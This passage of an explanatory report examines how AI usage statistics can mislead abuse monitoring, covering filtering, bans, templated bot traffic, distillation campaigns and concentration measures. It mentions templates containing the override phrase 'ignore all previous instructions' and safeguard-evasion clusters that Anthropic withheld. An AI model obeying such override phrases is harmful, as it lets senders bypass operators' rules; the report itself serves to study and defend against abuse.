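Google's fairly good result for 2009 may come from a model already trained on data from that outbreak. Over the whole period, combining search data with official figures worked better than using either alone. But in 2012–13, adding Google's estimate to the recent official figures made the result slightly worse, so the benefit depends on how the model combines them. ARGO also missed that winter's peak, by a week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends.

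Yang and colleagues knew about Google's failures when they designed ARGO and tested it on past seasons, which makes good results easier to get. But other teams have had similar results with different methods. Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with older CDC figures, the time of year and Google's own recent errors. In 2013–14 the average error fell from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to rule out luck, but the improvement was statistically significant across the ten regions they also examined.

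Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics had judged the service too harshly. Most had compared it with the CDC's final figures, but health officials must act on early figures, which the CDC revises as late reports arrive. Google's mean squared error was still about two and a half times that of the early figures, excluding 2012–13, the season that made the service notorious. When Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of data, the error fell by 44%, to below that of the official data alone. For 2012–13, the correction cut the error from 5.75 to 0.62, but the official data alone had an error of 0.43, so an analyst using this method would have done better that season to ignore the searches.

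### Chat logs and the missing count

Much of this applies to AI usage. In the invented country where questions about poison rose sixfold, a televised murder trial could have caused the rise, and a filter built for week-long bursts of news would fail if the trial lasted two months. An analyst can compare the dates of the questions and the news, as the researchers did for loss of smell. If the questions rose in the week the trial opened, the news becomes the most likely explanation, though a trial can also give someone the idea of poisoning somebody.

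AI companies change their products constantly, and OpenAI's new image tool has already shifted the mix of topics in ChatGPT. If a chatbot starts suggesting follow-up questions, such as whether a plant is safe for pets, the count of poison questions could rise, just as suggested searches may have raised the count of flu searches. The company knows when it made such a change, but an outsider may not.

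Secrecy also causes problems in both fields. Google hid its search terms so that nobody could distort the estimates, and Anthropic hides its exact cluster settings so that abusers can't stay below them. Both reasons are sensible, but the secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on whatever the company releases. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as output from Google's 2009 model contained output from the 2008 model, and they could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had saved an old copy of the website. They tried to ask Google about the discrepancies in its data but could not find anyone to contact.

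Chat logs have a large advantage over searches. A search for "arsenic" is a single word, while a conversation about it may mention the crime novel, old wallpaper or televised trial that prompted the question. Google's flu database also held no information about who had searched, so nobody could trace an odd rise to its source. An AI company can often look at the accounts behind a spike and read a sample of their conversations. With the same access, Google's engineers might have recognised a news-driven surge in days. But much of the advantage disappears when a model reduces each conversation to a two-sentence summary that omits the reason for the question.

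The results of AI monitoring, however, are much harder to check. Flu had a weekly official count, and everything researchers learned about Google's errors came from it. Most harms from AI have no such count. No agency reports each week how many people used a chatbot to plan a poisoning or to write posts for a fake account. Without those figures, the first bracket of ARGO's equation is empty, and there is nothing to fit the weights in the second to. A health official in January 2013 who had only Google's chart would have concluded that the country was having its worst flu season in a decade, and no later report would have corrected the mistake.

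Some harms have a partial substitute, such as calls to a poisons hotline or reports of fraud to the police. However, these count all poisonings and all fraud, and AI may have contributed to very few of them. A hotline that receives 100 calls in an average week will typically vary by about ten calls either way by chance, so three extra calls a week that began with a chatbot would be almost impossible to detect. Even the flu count was flawed, since people with mild symptoms are more likely to see a doctor when flu is in the news. Olson and colleagues therefore put "ground truth" in quotation marks when they described it.

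AI companies can still check individual cases, as Anthropic did when it investigated suspicious clusters and banned the accounts behind them. Over time, such investigations could show what proportion of alarms are justified, but not how much abuse raised no alarm. Google Flu Trends failed to raise an alarm in the spring of 2009, when its estimates stayed low during a real outbreak.

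## The case for outside checks: what company figures leave out

Nobody publishes a weekly count of harm from AI, so outside researchers have collected conversations that the companies did not choose. The AI Observatory, which reported its findings in August 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to compare such data with the companies' own. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab, led the project. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that their team combined seven datasets that earlier researchers had gathered with users' consent. The combined data contain 24,521 conversations and 85,633 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply) from 5,000 people who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

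Reuel told Guo that company reports have "no independent source to corroborate" them. A company decides which conversations to count before anyone else sees a percentage. Readers who don't know which conversations the company removed can't tell whether a percentage rose because users changed their behavior or because of the removal.

The Observatory's team tested one such decision, Anthropic's choice to keep only the conversations that match a job task in its studies of AI at work. By the team's count, this method would have thrown out nearly 48% of the Observatory's data.

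A personal blog post, Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), gives two rates for harassment and hate (27.5% and 5.66%) and two for sexual content (16.7% and 2.4%). Each pair probably describes one collection of conversations before and after filtering. The post calls the lower numbers Anthropic's published figures, which would suggest that Anthropic reports only a fifth of the harassment. But it also says that the researchers applied Anthropic's filter to the Observatory's own conversations, and a test of a filter needs both numbers to come from the same data. If so, the figures can't be used to estimate how much harassment occurs on Claude.

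If the filter removed 48% of the conversations and left a rate of 5.66%, about half of those it removed must have counted as harassment or hate. That is hard to believe unless the label is very broad. *WildChat* (2024), which describes one of the seven datasets, reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.70% of it for harassment, 0.14% for hate and 5.93% for sexual content. The Observatory's rate for harassment and hate before filtering is more than thirty times as high. The other six datasets may explain some of this, and so may scoring whole conversations instead of single messages, but the two teams probably also meant different things by harassment. The Observatory's numbers help show what a work filter removes, but they are poor evidence of how often people are abusive.

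### What the main studies remove

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that began Anthropic's Economic Index, covers conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans but leaves out business plans and all API traffic. Its main analysis also excludes chats unrelated to any job task, and its cluster analysis excludes chats that Anthropic had flagged as abusive.

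OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT also covered only consumer plans. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that the company excluded messages from logged-out users, under-18s, users who had opted out of training, and accounts since deleted or banned. If more teenagers had begun asking ChatGPT about self-harm, the study could not have shown it.

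Microsoft's studies exclude different data. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which covers the Copilot assistant for office work, omits educational institutions and data under EU Data Boundary restrictions, so a change confined to that data would not appear in its results. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which covers the Bing version of Copilot, excludes users with fewer than five conversations because its subject is repeat users. Someone who opens a new account for every few requests would therefore be left out.

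Companies also leave some subjects unmeasured. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several usage reports and notes that those from AI providers don't estimate political content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticizes recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic for never mentioning erotic content, and treats the omission as a reason to doubt what the companies disclose. This criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, whose Clio paper described sexually explicit role-play. A report about work may also leave out erotic content simply because it falls outside the report's subject.

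Activity can also move to a product that a study doesn't cover. The Information noticed that coding made up 4.2% of use in OpenAI's 2025 study and 36.9% in Anthropic's, and suggested that OpenAI's users may be doing their programming in Codex or in other companies' coding apps. If people began writing malicious software in Codex, the ChatGPT figures might not change.

Even two sets of figures from the same company may not be comparable. In OpenAI's October 2026 data, coding help falls to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). But the 2025 study put it at 4.2%, so anyone who combined the two would see a rise where OpenAI's newer series has a fall. The figures for information-seeking also differ, with less growth in the newer series than in OpenAI's earlier data (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

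### How removing banned accounts creates a rise

Leaving out banned accounts is the omission most likely to mislead anyone tracking abuse, because companies take time to find the accounts they ban. Suppose abusers hold 1,000 conversations on a service every month, always through new accounts. Each month the company bans 30% of the abusive accounts still open from earlier months. At the end of June, a researcher receives the year's data so far, without the history of any banned account.

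| Month | Abusive conversations that took place | Still in the data at the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 168 |
| February | 1,000 | 240 |
| March | 1,000 | 343 |
| April | 1,000 | 490 |
| May | 1,000 | 700 |
| June | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The researcher sees abuse rise almost sixfold, even though it never changed, because January's accounts have been through five rounds of bans and June's through none. If the researcher asked for the data again at the end of December, June's figure would have fallen to 118 and the apparent surge would be in the autumn instead. Comparing two copies of the same month's data, taken at different times, is a good test for this error.

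Bans can hide a real spike as well. If a network of fake accounts produced 5,000 conversations in one week of March and the company banned all of them in April, a study published in the summer would show no spike in March. The company's safety staff could still see it if they kept the banned accounts in their own records.

A filter that keeps only work-related questions can also hide a jump in our small country's data. Of its usual 20 poison questions a week, perhaps two come from pest controllers and the rest from curious people at home. If a televised murder trial prompts viewers to ask 100 more, the full count rises from 20 to 120, but the work-related count stays at two because the filter drops the viewers' questions.

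Changing the filter can also increase a topic's share by shrinking the total. If a stricter version removed 48% of conversations instead of 20%, the share of any topic it didn't affect would rise by more than half.

### A headline about rich countries

Readers who see only a headline are unlikely to learn what the figures leave out. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* covered a new edition of the Economic Index under the headline "Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns". *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects that the country figures come mainly from consumers using one company's chatbot. People in a country with little Claude use may be using ChatGPT instead. Any effect on a country's economy would also depend heavily on firms, which often use the API. Work accounted for 74% of API use, compared with 46%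 of use on Claude.ai.

Anthropic's report contained no estimate of AI's effect on wages, output or growth. The headline relied largely on a remark by Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, about future risks. The remark was reasonable, but it was a warning rather than a finding from usage data.

The critique is less convincing on Anthropic's own claim that income explains much of the difference in use between countries. Anthropic fitted one line through all the countries and found that 1% higher GDP per person was associated with about 0.7% more use. The critic divided the countries into three income groups, fitted a line to each, and left out Seychelles, an outlier that may reflect rerouted traffic. Among middle-income countries, income then explained only about 17% of the variation in use.

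But countries within one income group have fairly similar incomes, so income differences explain less of the variation in their use. Height predicts weight very well in a group of toddlers and adults but rather badly in a class of ten-year-olds, which doesn't mean height is unimportant. The critique's growth figures even slightly support the headline. Between August and November 2025, median growth in use was 26% in high-income countries, 22% in low-income ones and 14% in middle-income ones, though the critic calls this inconclusive.

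The critic could reanalyze the numbers because Anthropic had published them, which is much of the case for publishing. But the country figures left out business use, and the critic had no way to add it from the published data.

### Why companies filter, and a pilot that let outsiders in

Most of the exclusions have good reasons. People who opt out of training have asked for some control over their chats, and children's conversations deserve particular care. Handa and colleagues studied which tasks in the economy people do with AI, so a conversation about a divorce was irrelevant to them. They left out business customers because they were studying individual use. The same exclusions are a problem when someone searches the results for signs of harm.

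OpenAI argues that its regular Signals releases give outsiders a standard reference point for independent analysis and scrutiny. The releases help with trends, but outsiders can't use them to scrutinise messages that OpenAI removed before calculating the shares. Anthropic concedes much of the outsiders' argument, writing that analyses by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions", and it tried a partial remedy in spring 2026.

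Anthropic's pilot let three outside groups design studies of Claude users: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose groups it already knew. Each group wrote questions, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user. Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations and gave the groups only categories and counts.

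The samples again excluded business plans and API customers. METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

By contract, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and anything that might help people break its rules. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic staff checked every cluster before releasing the results, and they edited or removed some. Anthropic says these clusters accounted for 4.28% of conversations in Stanford's data, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. Staff released most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

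That is a sensible precaution, but it removes data a safety researcher would very much want to see. If a new trick for defeating the safeguards had spread during those weeks, it would probably have been in the missing few per cent. Anthropic told the groups which clusters it had changed and why, so they knew roughly how much was missing, whereas readers of an ordinary company report often don't.

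Mistakes were harder to find than omissions. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withdrew all answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them unreliable. Anthropic's own staff refine such questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made that impractical for the outside groups.

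The researchers therefore chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the sampling, the reading and the final decision on what to release. The researchers could request aggregate results but could not see the underlying records. The pilot was also not a check on Anthropic's abuse figures, because clusters are a poor measure of how common a harm is.

METR's study comes closest to a design that could test a spike, because its sampling window included the release of a new Claude model, allowing a comparison of use before and after. A team investigating a rise in poison questions could do the same by fixing its categories in advance and applying them to the weeks before and after the rise. Privacy need not rule this out, since specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Anthropic found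 the program slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it.

### Conversations that users give away

Researchers who want to read the conversations themselves depend on people to donate them. The Observatory's 24,521 conversations over three years come to about 700 a month worldwide. If 0.2% were about poisons, the team would see one or two a month. By comparison, Google's ATLAS study used 15 million conversations from more than 150 countries, according to Nordqvist's *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* analysed 202,590 donated conversations, but they came from only 1,252 people in four countries, so a few very active users could change how common a rare topic appears.

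Public chat logs are also often out of date. *sharetrawl* (2026), a collection of 244,484 chats that users had shared publicly, reports that public datasets usually lag by six to twelve months and that many redact harmful output. Its own collection updates weekly and keeps harmful output, but users choose which chats to share, and few will share those in which they planned a crime such as fraud.

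WildChat's users had to accept a notice that their data might be published. The notice doesn't seem to have made them avoid sexual content, which made up 5.93% of the data, but it would discourage anyone with a serious secret. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found many prompts with identical templates, so some of the traffic didn't come from people typing.

Outside researchers filter their data too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dropped WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before looking for failures. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) used a model to discard chats unrelated to work, much as Anthropic does. But WildChat is public, so a sceptic can restore the excluded conversations and repeat the count.

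The objections that outside datasets are too small and too old are becoming weaker. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 paid American volunteers, covering July to October 2025. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is far larger, with 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an American panel of 73,852 people between July 2025 and June 2026. Its weekly figures follow the school calendar as expected, with questions about schoolwork climbing in late August and falling by half over the winter break.

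The Rutgers panel supplies about 65,000 conversations a week. If 0.2% of them concerned poisons, that would be about 130, and a sixfold rise to nearly 800 would be hard to miss. But the panel is self-selected, and people who let a university study their chats are unlikely to be running scam networks.

That bias is useful for checking a spike. If a company reported a surge of questions about poison in the United States and the panel showed one too, ordinary people would probably be asking them. If the panel showed no surge, an analyst would have more reason to suspect a program, a ring of fake accounts or a change in the company's own labels. In a small country, the analyst would first have to recruit a panel.

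## Is the traffic from people or from programs?

WildChat-4.8M is an enlarged version of the WildChat collection, with conversations from March 2023 to July 2025. After September 2024, the number of conversations per day shows a series of huge spikes, and so does the number of network addresses they came from. Someone who saw only those two counts would probably conclude that many new users had arrived. WildChat is public, so anyone can check that conclusion by reading the conversations.

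In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) traced the spikes to templated traffic. They counted the first 500 characters of a conversation, or about 80 words, as a template if at least 100 conversations shared them exactly. Thousands of people may ask the same question, but they won't all use the same 80 words. The 774 templates they found accounted for 39% of roughly 3.2 million conversations.

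The ten most common templates account for about 17% of the collection. The table below combines templates from this group that have similar tasks. Its last column gives a false conclusion that an analyst might draw from topic counts alone.

| Task in the fixed opening | Conversations | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Chat in character in a group for Blockman Go, an online game | 200,698 | People are turning to AI for company |
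| Write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 145,547 | Interest in art is growing |
| Generate examples of fast, slow and creative thinking | 44,020 | The public has discovered psychology |
| Check or summarise job adverts (two templates) | 39,134 | More people are looking for work |
| Describe films and series in Russian | 33,691 | Russian speakers want something to watch |
| Tidy ingredient lists or translate recipes into French (two templates) | 32,688 | Home cooking is back |
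| Write questions and answers in Vietnamese | 21,045 | Students in Vietnam are revising for exams |
| Label names and ideas in financial text | 18,348 | People are worried about money |

The game bot alone accounted for 6.27% of all conversations, and the Midjourney prompts for 4.55%. Every template in the table except the Midjourney one had its burst of activity during the late spikes.

Some of this traffic could also set off a safety alarm. The film template and both job-advert templates tell the model to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase people often use when trying to override a chatbot's rules. A filter for that phrase would find 72,825 conversations from these templates, arriving in bursts, even though the senders were trying to get film descriptions written and job adverts sorted.

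Conversations that follow a template can still come from people. The Midjourney opening may have been a popular prompt that people copied and pasted, which would explain why its use didn't follow the spikes. The game bot may have passed on messages from many players. In that case real people wrote the messages, but the 200,698 conversations are in the data because whoever set up the bot chose to send those messages to a free chatbot.

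### What the filters remove

Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to know how individuals' use of chatbots changes over time, so they had to remove traffic that didn't belong to individuals. They started by dropping every network address with conversations in more than three countries, states or languages, because it probably belonged to a shared network, and every address with more than 161 conversations. These rules removed 3,099 addresses (about 0.2% of the total) and 677,000 conversations (about 21%).

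The rules flag a program that works from one address, but also a university whose students share an address. They also flag some enthusiasts, since 161 conversations over the collection period is only one every five or six days.

They don't affect automated traffic that arrives from many addresses, and WildChat seems to contain a lot of it. During the spikes, the number of addresses rose along with the number of conversations, while the share of conversations from previously active addresses fell sharply. A rush of newcomers after a news story would produce the same pattern, but the repeated openings made a program the better explanation.

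Removing all templated conversations cut the spikes by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and addresses were still far too high to be normal. Hicke and Tomlinson think their strict definition missed other automated requests. For example, a translation program might send the same ten-word instruction followed by a different text each time, so no two requests would share their first 500 characters.

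For their main results they therefore ignored everything from September 2024 onwards. This removes the late spikes, but also all of real people's use of the service in its last eleven months. That is acceptable for research on long-term habits, but safety staff most need to understand the latest weeks.

Hicke and Tomlinson report that removing templates made no significant difference to the trends they observed before the cutoff, when text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations. But templates can distort the counts for narrow topics far more. If 0.5% of the conversations without a template were about cooking, that would be about 10,000 conversations, and including the two recipe templates would more than quadruple the count.

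### What abuse teams want to keep

Many of the programs behind such traffic are harmless. A batch job sends a model a long list of items, such as 10,000 products that a shop wants described. In late October 2026, OpenRouter's list of the models whose use had grown fastest over the previous week included five that were not newly added. Three of the five were batch versions, and use of each had grown by more than 999%.

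Other bulk traffic comes from people who break the rules, such as the search-engine spammers Anthropic found with Clio. Scam operations need the same few messages rewritten for hundreds of targets. Resellers pass on all their customers' requests through anywhere from a handful of accounts to thousands. Some senders collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own models. The thinking exercises and the Vietnamese questions in WildChat look like this kind of collection, because the senders asked for "synthetic data" in the first case and answers with step-by-step explanations in the second, both of which are common in training sets.

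In its February 2026 account of distillation, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI developers. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly by publication, so the attribution rests on Anthropic's evidence.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it best shows how misleading a topic count can be. According to Anthropic, some of the prompts asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to steer conversations away from the subject. A public opinion researcher who saw a surge in these topics might conclude that more people were curious about Chinese politics or less afraid to ask about it, when the surge would have been evidence of the opposite.

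The same traffic would have been what Anthropic's abuse team was looking for, but fraud contaminates the data for anyone who reads it as a record of public interest. No single cleaned dataset can therefore serve both groups. If a company deletes the fake accounts before it publishes its figures, the topic shares better reflect what people want to know, but outsiders can no longer see the abuse. If it keeps them, a busy network of fake accounts can look like a change in public mood.

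Publishing figures both with and without automated traffic would take a company little extra work. Hicke and Tomlinson do this in an appendix, which shows charts of the full WildChat data beside charts that leave out the templated conversations. The gap between two such curves shows when automated traffic rose and by how much.

Resellers don't fit neatly into either set of figures. Their accounts break the rules, but many of the questions sent through them come from ordinary people who may have no other way to reach the model. Abuse teams are right to close the accounts. If researchers then delete the conversations, though, they lose evidence of real public interest, possibly from the people they know least about.

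Knowing whether traffic comes from a person or a program also doesn't establish whether it is harmful. The job-advert template was almost certainly a program, and its use was routine and lawful. The Cambodian scam network that OpenAI banned had human workers, whose debts and fines were on record, so even a perfect test for human typing might have cleared them.

### When a model is free

A giveaway can change who uses a model very quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues saw this in OpenRouter's records for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. For most of the period they studied, programming made up the great majority of xAI's traffic, often more than 80% of tokens. In late November 2025, the shares of technology, role-play and academic topics rose noticeably. Some consumer apps were offering an xAI model for free at the time, and the researchers think this brought in many people who weren't developers.

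Suppose developers send a model 1,000 requests a day, ten of which are role-play. A giveaway then brings in another 1,000 requests from the general public, 200 of them role-play. The share of role-play rises from 1% to 10.5%, although the original users haven't changed their behavior. A safety team might well notice the increase, because the role-play category in OpenRouter's data includes adult content, which made up 15.4% of role-play tokens across all models. An apparent surge in sexual requests could therefore be the result of the giveaway.

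Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming requests by provider because its model had been free for part of the period. That was sensible for a chart about which models developers choose. In safety monitoring, the same exclusion would hide new users who arrived during the free period, and they may be the ones who need watching.

Price usually seems to matter less than this. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, which implies that a model at half the price would get about 3 to 5% more. However, this compares different models, so it doesn't measure what happens when one model's price falls. The chart behind it also uses a logarithmic price scale, which can't show a price of zero.

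In OpenRouter's rankings from late October 2026, use of a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash grew by more than 999% in a week, to 12.6 trillion tokens, making it the fourth most used model on the service. In roughly the same week, all of MiniMax's models together received only 2.0% of text requests. This suggests that the requests were unusually long, as requests from coding tools and other software tend to be, but OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure the number of users.

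On the latest day listed, the free version had dropped out of the top ten, while use of the paid version had doubled in a day to 678 billion tokens. A free offer may have ended, though OpenRouter gives no reason for the change. OpenRouter ranks the two versions separately, so anyone tracking only the paid one would have seen a sudden surge while total use of the model was probably falling.

New users can also change the mix of topics without any obvious sign that they are the cause. Hicke and Tomlinson examined about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024, after Microsoft had removed traffic that was probably automated. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. When the researchers followed individuals, most hardly changed, but people who joined later had different habits from the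 start. The overall percentages could easily be misread as people learning to use the tool for harder tasks.

The same method would help with a spike. An analyst can recalculate the topic's share using only accounts that existed before the rise. If poison questions have risen sixfold overall but stayed level among the older accounts, the increase came from new accounts, and the next step is to find out who is using them.

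### The students who seemed to leave

In August 2025 Futurism used figures from OpenRouter to report that ChatGPT use fell when American schools closed for the summer. Average use dropped 54%, from 79.6 billion tokens a day in May to 36.7 billion in June, after a peak of 97.4 billion on 27 May. Use also dipped on weekends, though by less, which seemed to support the link to schools.

The idea was already two years old. When ChatGPT's web traffic fell 9.7% in June 2023, Fortune (2023) and others connected the decline with homework. But according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Continued to Gain Traffic in June, Beating the “Summer Slump”* (2024), visits in June 2024 were heading for a record, 15.6% above May, soon after OpenAI had released a new model. Pupils may have been away that summer too, and new users may have more than replaced them.

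The 2025 chart has a more basic problem. OpenRouter's records cover requests that its customers send to OpenAI's models, often through other software, but they don't cover ChatGPT. A pupil who used ChatGPT to finish an essay would not have been in the data in either May or June.

The size of the fall should also have made people suspicious. Futurism put OpenRouter's user base at 2.5 million. Even if all of them had been students, each would have had to use about 17,000 fewer tokens a day, or some 13,000 English words, to account for the fall. Someone who uploads long documents can easily use that many, but it is unlikely that every user of a service aimed largely at developers did. American schools and colleges also finish on dates spread over many weeks, which should produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden one.

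Similarweb's *ChatGPT Monthly Visits*, a separate estimate of visits to the ChatGPT website itself, describes only a small decrease from May to June 2025, followed by a 6% rise to 5.72 billion in July, when most American pupils were still on holiday. Similarweb's web figures leave out the phone apps, as Epoch AI points out, so they could have missed some of a decline. But they would have missed a 54% fall only if people had abandoned the app in huge numbers while continuing to visit the website.

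A brief surge in the use of one model is a better explanation. DataFunTalk's *What 2025’s AI API Market Data Reveals About the Future*, a summary of OpenRouter's figures for the first half of the year, describes use of OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini as volatile, with a spike in May. If that spike explains the fall, May was the unusual month and June was closer to normal. DataFunTalk gives no daily figures for the model, so the spike may not account for the whole fall. It suspects that OpenAI's marketing caused the spike but offers no evidence, and the senders remain unidentified. They could have been the customers of one popular app or a single company with a lot of text to process.

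In September, TechRadar linked the new school year to a rise in usage, with OpenAI's models processing 78.3 billion tokens through OpenRouter in one day. GPT-4.1 Mini handled 26.9 billion of them. Without it, the total would still have been well above June's average, so this rise was broader than the one in May. But GPT-4.1 Mini could have accounted for as much as two thirds of the increase.

Students probably use ChatGPT less in the summer. The Rutgers panel, which follows real people, found that questions about schoolwork track the school calendar. But the OpenRouter chart isn't evidence of a summer drop in student use. People don't scrutinize a chart enough when it agrees with what they already believe, and the same would be true of a spike in requests about a weapon they were already worried about.

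Other readings of OpenRouter's figures also assume that the traffic comes from people. Tunguz (2025), an investor, noticed that OpenAI was the only provider with a large share of science traffic and suggested that academics had formed lasting habits with ChatGPT. But Aubakirova and colleagues found that 80.4% of science tokens on OpenRouter were labeled as machine learning and AI. They also found that science fell from more than half of OpenAI's tokens earlier in 2025 to less than 15% late in the year, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting habit. Their topic data begin in May, the month of the GPT-4o-mini spike. One large sender could have produced both the spike and the science traffic, though nobody has shown this.

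### Counting the senders

A chart is sometimes enough to spot a heavy user. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote a plugin that lets people send requests to OpenRouter from his command-line tool, and OpenRouter publishes a chart of the plugin's combined use. In *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, Willison (2025) noticed that one model, Qwen3 14B, had processed 480 million tokens in a month, while the next on the list had processed 31.7 million. He guessed that somebody had been running a lot of traffic through it. On a large service, nobody can spot a heavy user by eye, so an analyst needs a calculation to find one.

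The simplest check is to compare the number of accounts with the number of conversations. If conversations about poison in our small country rise from 20 a week to 120, and the number of accounts having them also rises from 20 to 120, interest seems to have spread. If the number of accounts rises only from 20 to 21, one new account is having many of the conversations.

A plain count of accounts can still hide a dominant sender, because it gives the same weight to an account with one request as to an account with a million. The effective number of accounts corrects for this:

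effective number = 1/Σs²

Here s is one account's share of the traffic, and Σs² is the sum of every account's squared share. When all accounts send equal amounts, the effective number equals the ordinary count. For example, ten accounts with 10% each give Σs² = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and 1/0.1 is 10.

Suppose that one account sends 50% of the traffic and fifty others send 1% each. The squared shares add up to 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.255, and 1/0.255 is about 3.9. The traffic from these 51 accounts is therefore as concentrated as if it came from about four equal ones. The sum is also the probability that two requests picked at random come from the same account, which here is 25.5% (if the first request is put back before the second is picked).

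Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species, and political scientists use it to count the parties that matter in a parliament. With AI data, analysts should apply it only to conversations about the topic that rose. A program that sends 100 questions about poison may account for just 1% of a country's 10,000 conversations, so the figure for all traffic would barely move.

The table applies it to four invented explanations for the rise to 120 questions.

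| Who sent the 120 questions | Accounts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 120 residents, one question each | 120 | 120 |
| The usual 20 residents, plus one program sending 100 | 21 | 1.4 |
| The usual 20 residents, plus 100 fake accounts sending one each | 120 | 120 |
| The usual 20 residents, plus a homework app through which 100 pupils ask one each | 21 | 1.4 |

The measure separates the residents from the lone program very well. But it counts accounts rather than people, so it doesn't distinguish the residents from the fake accounts, or the program from the pupils. A reseller whose customers share an account has the same effect as the homework app, since many people are counted as one account.

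WildChat has the same problem with network addresses instead of accounts, since both conversations and addresses rose during its spikes. The average number of requests per account isn't a reliable sign of fraud either, because it can vary greatly between campaigns. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges per account, about five times the average for the three distillation campaigns combined.

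A company could publish the effective number beside each topic's share without naming any account. Readers would then know that a topic with 5,000 conversations and an effective number of 2 did not reflect a trend among the public. A very low number might reveal something about one large customer, so the company would need to round it or report it in broad ranges.

Comparing the openings of conversations can catch what account counts miss. If the 100 fake accounts all begin their questions with the same long instruction, they probably come from one source. As we saw with WildChat, exact matching misses templates with a short fixed part, and it would also miss the variations on one prompt that Anthropic described. Clio's comparison of meanings is better at recognising those variations. But a looser comparison also makes more false matches. For example, a televised murder trial will lead thousands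 of people to ask nearly the same question about the same poison. Even an exact match can be innocent, as when a teacher gives 120 pupils a worksheet and they all paste in the same paragraph.

A daily rhythm is another sign of human use. A program that runs around the clock sends about 4.2% of its requests in each hour of the day, while people mostly stop at night. An analyst can compare the hourly curve for the extra questions with the usual curve for that country. If the extra traffic is flat, a program probably sent it. Timing can also link accounts. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns.

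However, many programs are active only when people are. A customer-service bot is busy when customers are awake, and a company may start its batch job every weekday at nine. Weekend dips like those in the 2025 chart are just as typical of offices as of schools. The curve also needs enough data. With 120 questions in a week, each hour of the day gets about five, and chance alone could produce a dip that looks like night.

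The analyst must also know the senders' time zone, and the recorded location may not reveal it, as with bot traffic that appeared to come from the Chinese city of Lanzhou. People outside the company often can't run this test. OpenRouter, for instance, totals the usage in its public rankings by day, so they contain no hourly curve.

A provider can run all of these checks together, and a crude program will fail most of them. But an office full of people running a scam could pass every one. It may have dozens of accounts with similar workloads and staff who write in their own words, and its traffic may drop when they stop for lunch.

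## Is the traffic from where it appears to be?

Even when the senders are people, they may not be in the country recorded in the data. An AI company has to infer a user's location from the network address behind a request, the billing address, the account details or the language of the conversation. An apparent rise in questions about poison from our small country may therefore have come from people on another continent.

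### Four clues to a country

A network address is a number used to send a reply back to the machine that made the request. Specialist firms sell databases that match blocks of addresses to places, using registration records, technical measurements and information from network operators. The databases contain errors because blocks change owners, and because a mobile network may connect a whole region to the internet through one city. If a firm knows only the country, its database may give a default location, such as a point in the middle of that country. This doesn't affect a table of countries, but it can make a table of cities show many users in a place where nobody lives.

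Even a perfect IP geolocation database can locate only the last machine that traffic passes through before it reaches the service. A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's traffic through a server that may be abroad, and a proxy can do the same for a program's traffic. Software running in a cloud data centre has the data centre's IP address, wherever the software's owner lives.

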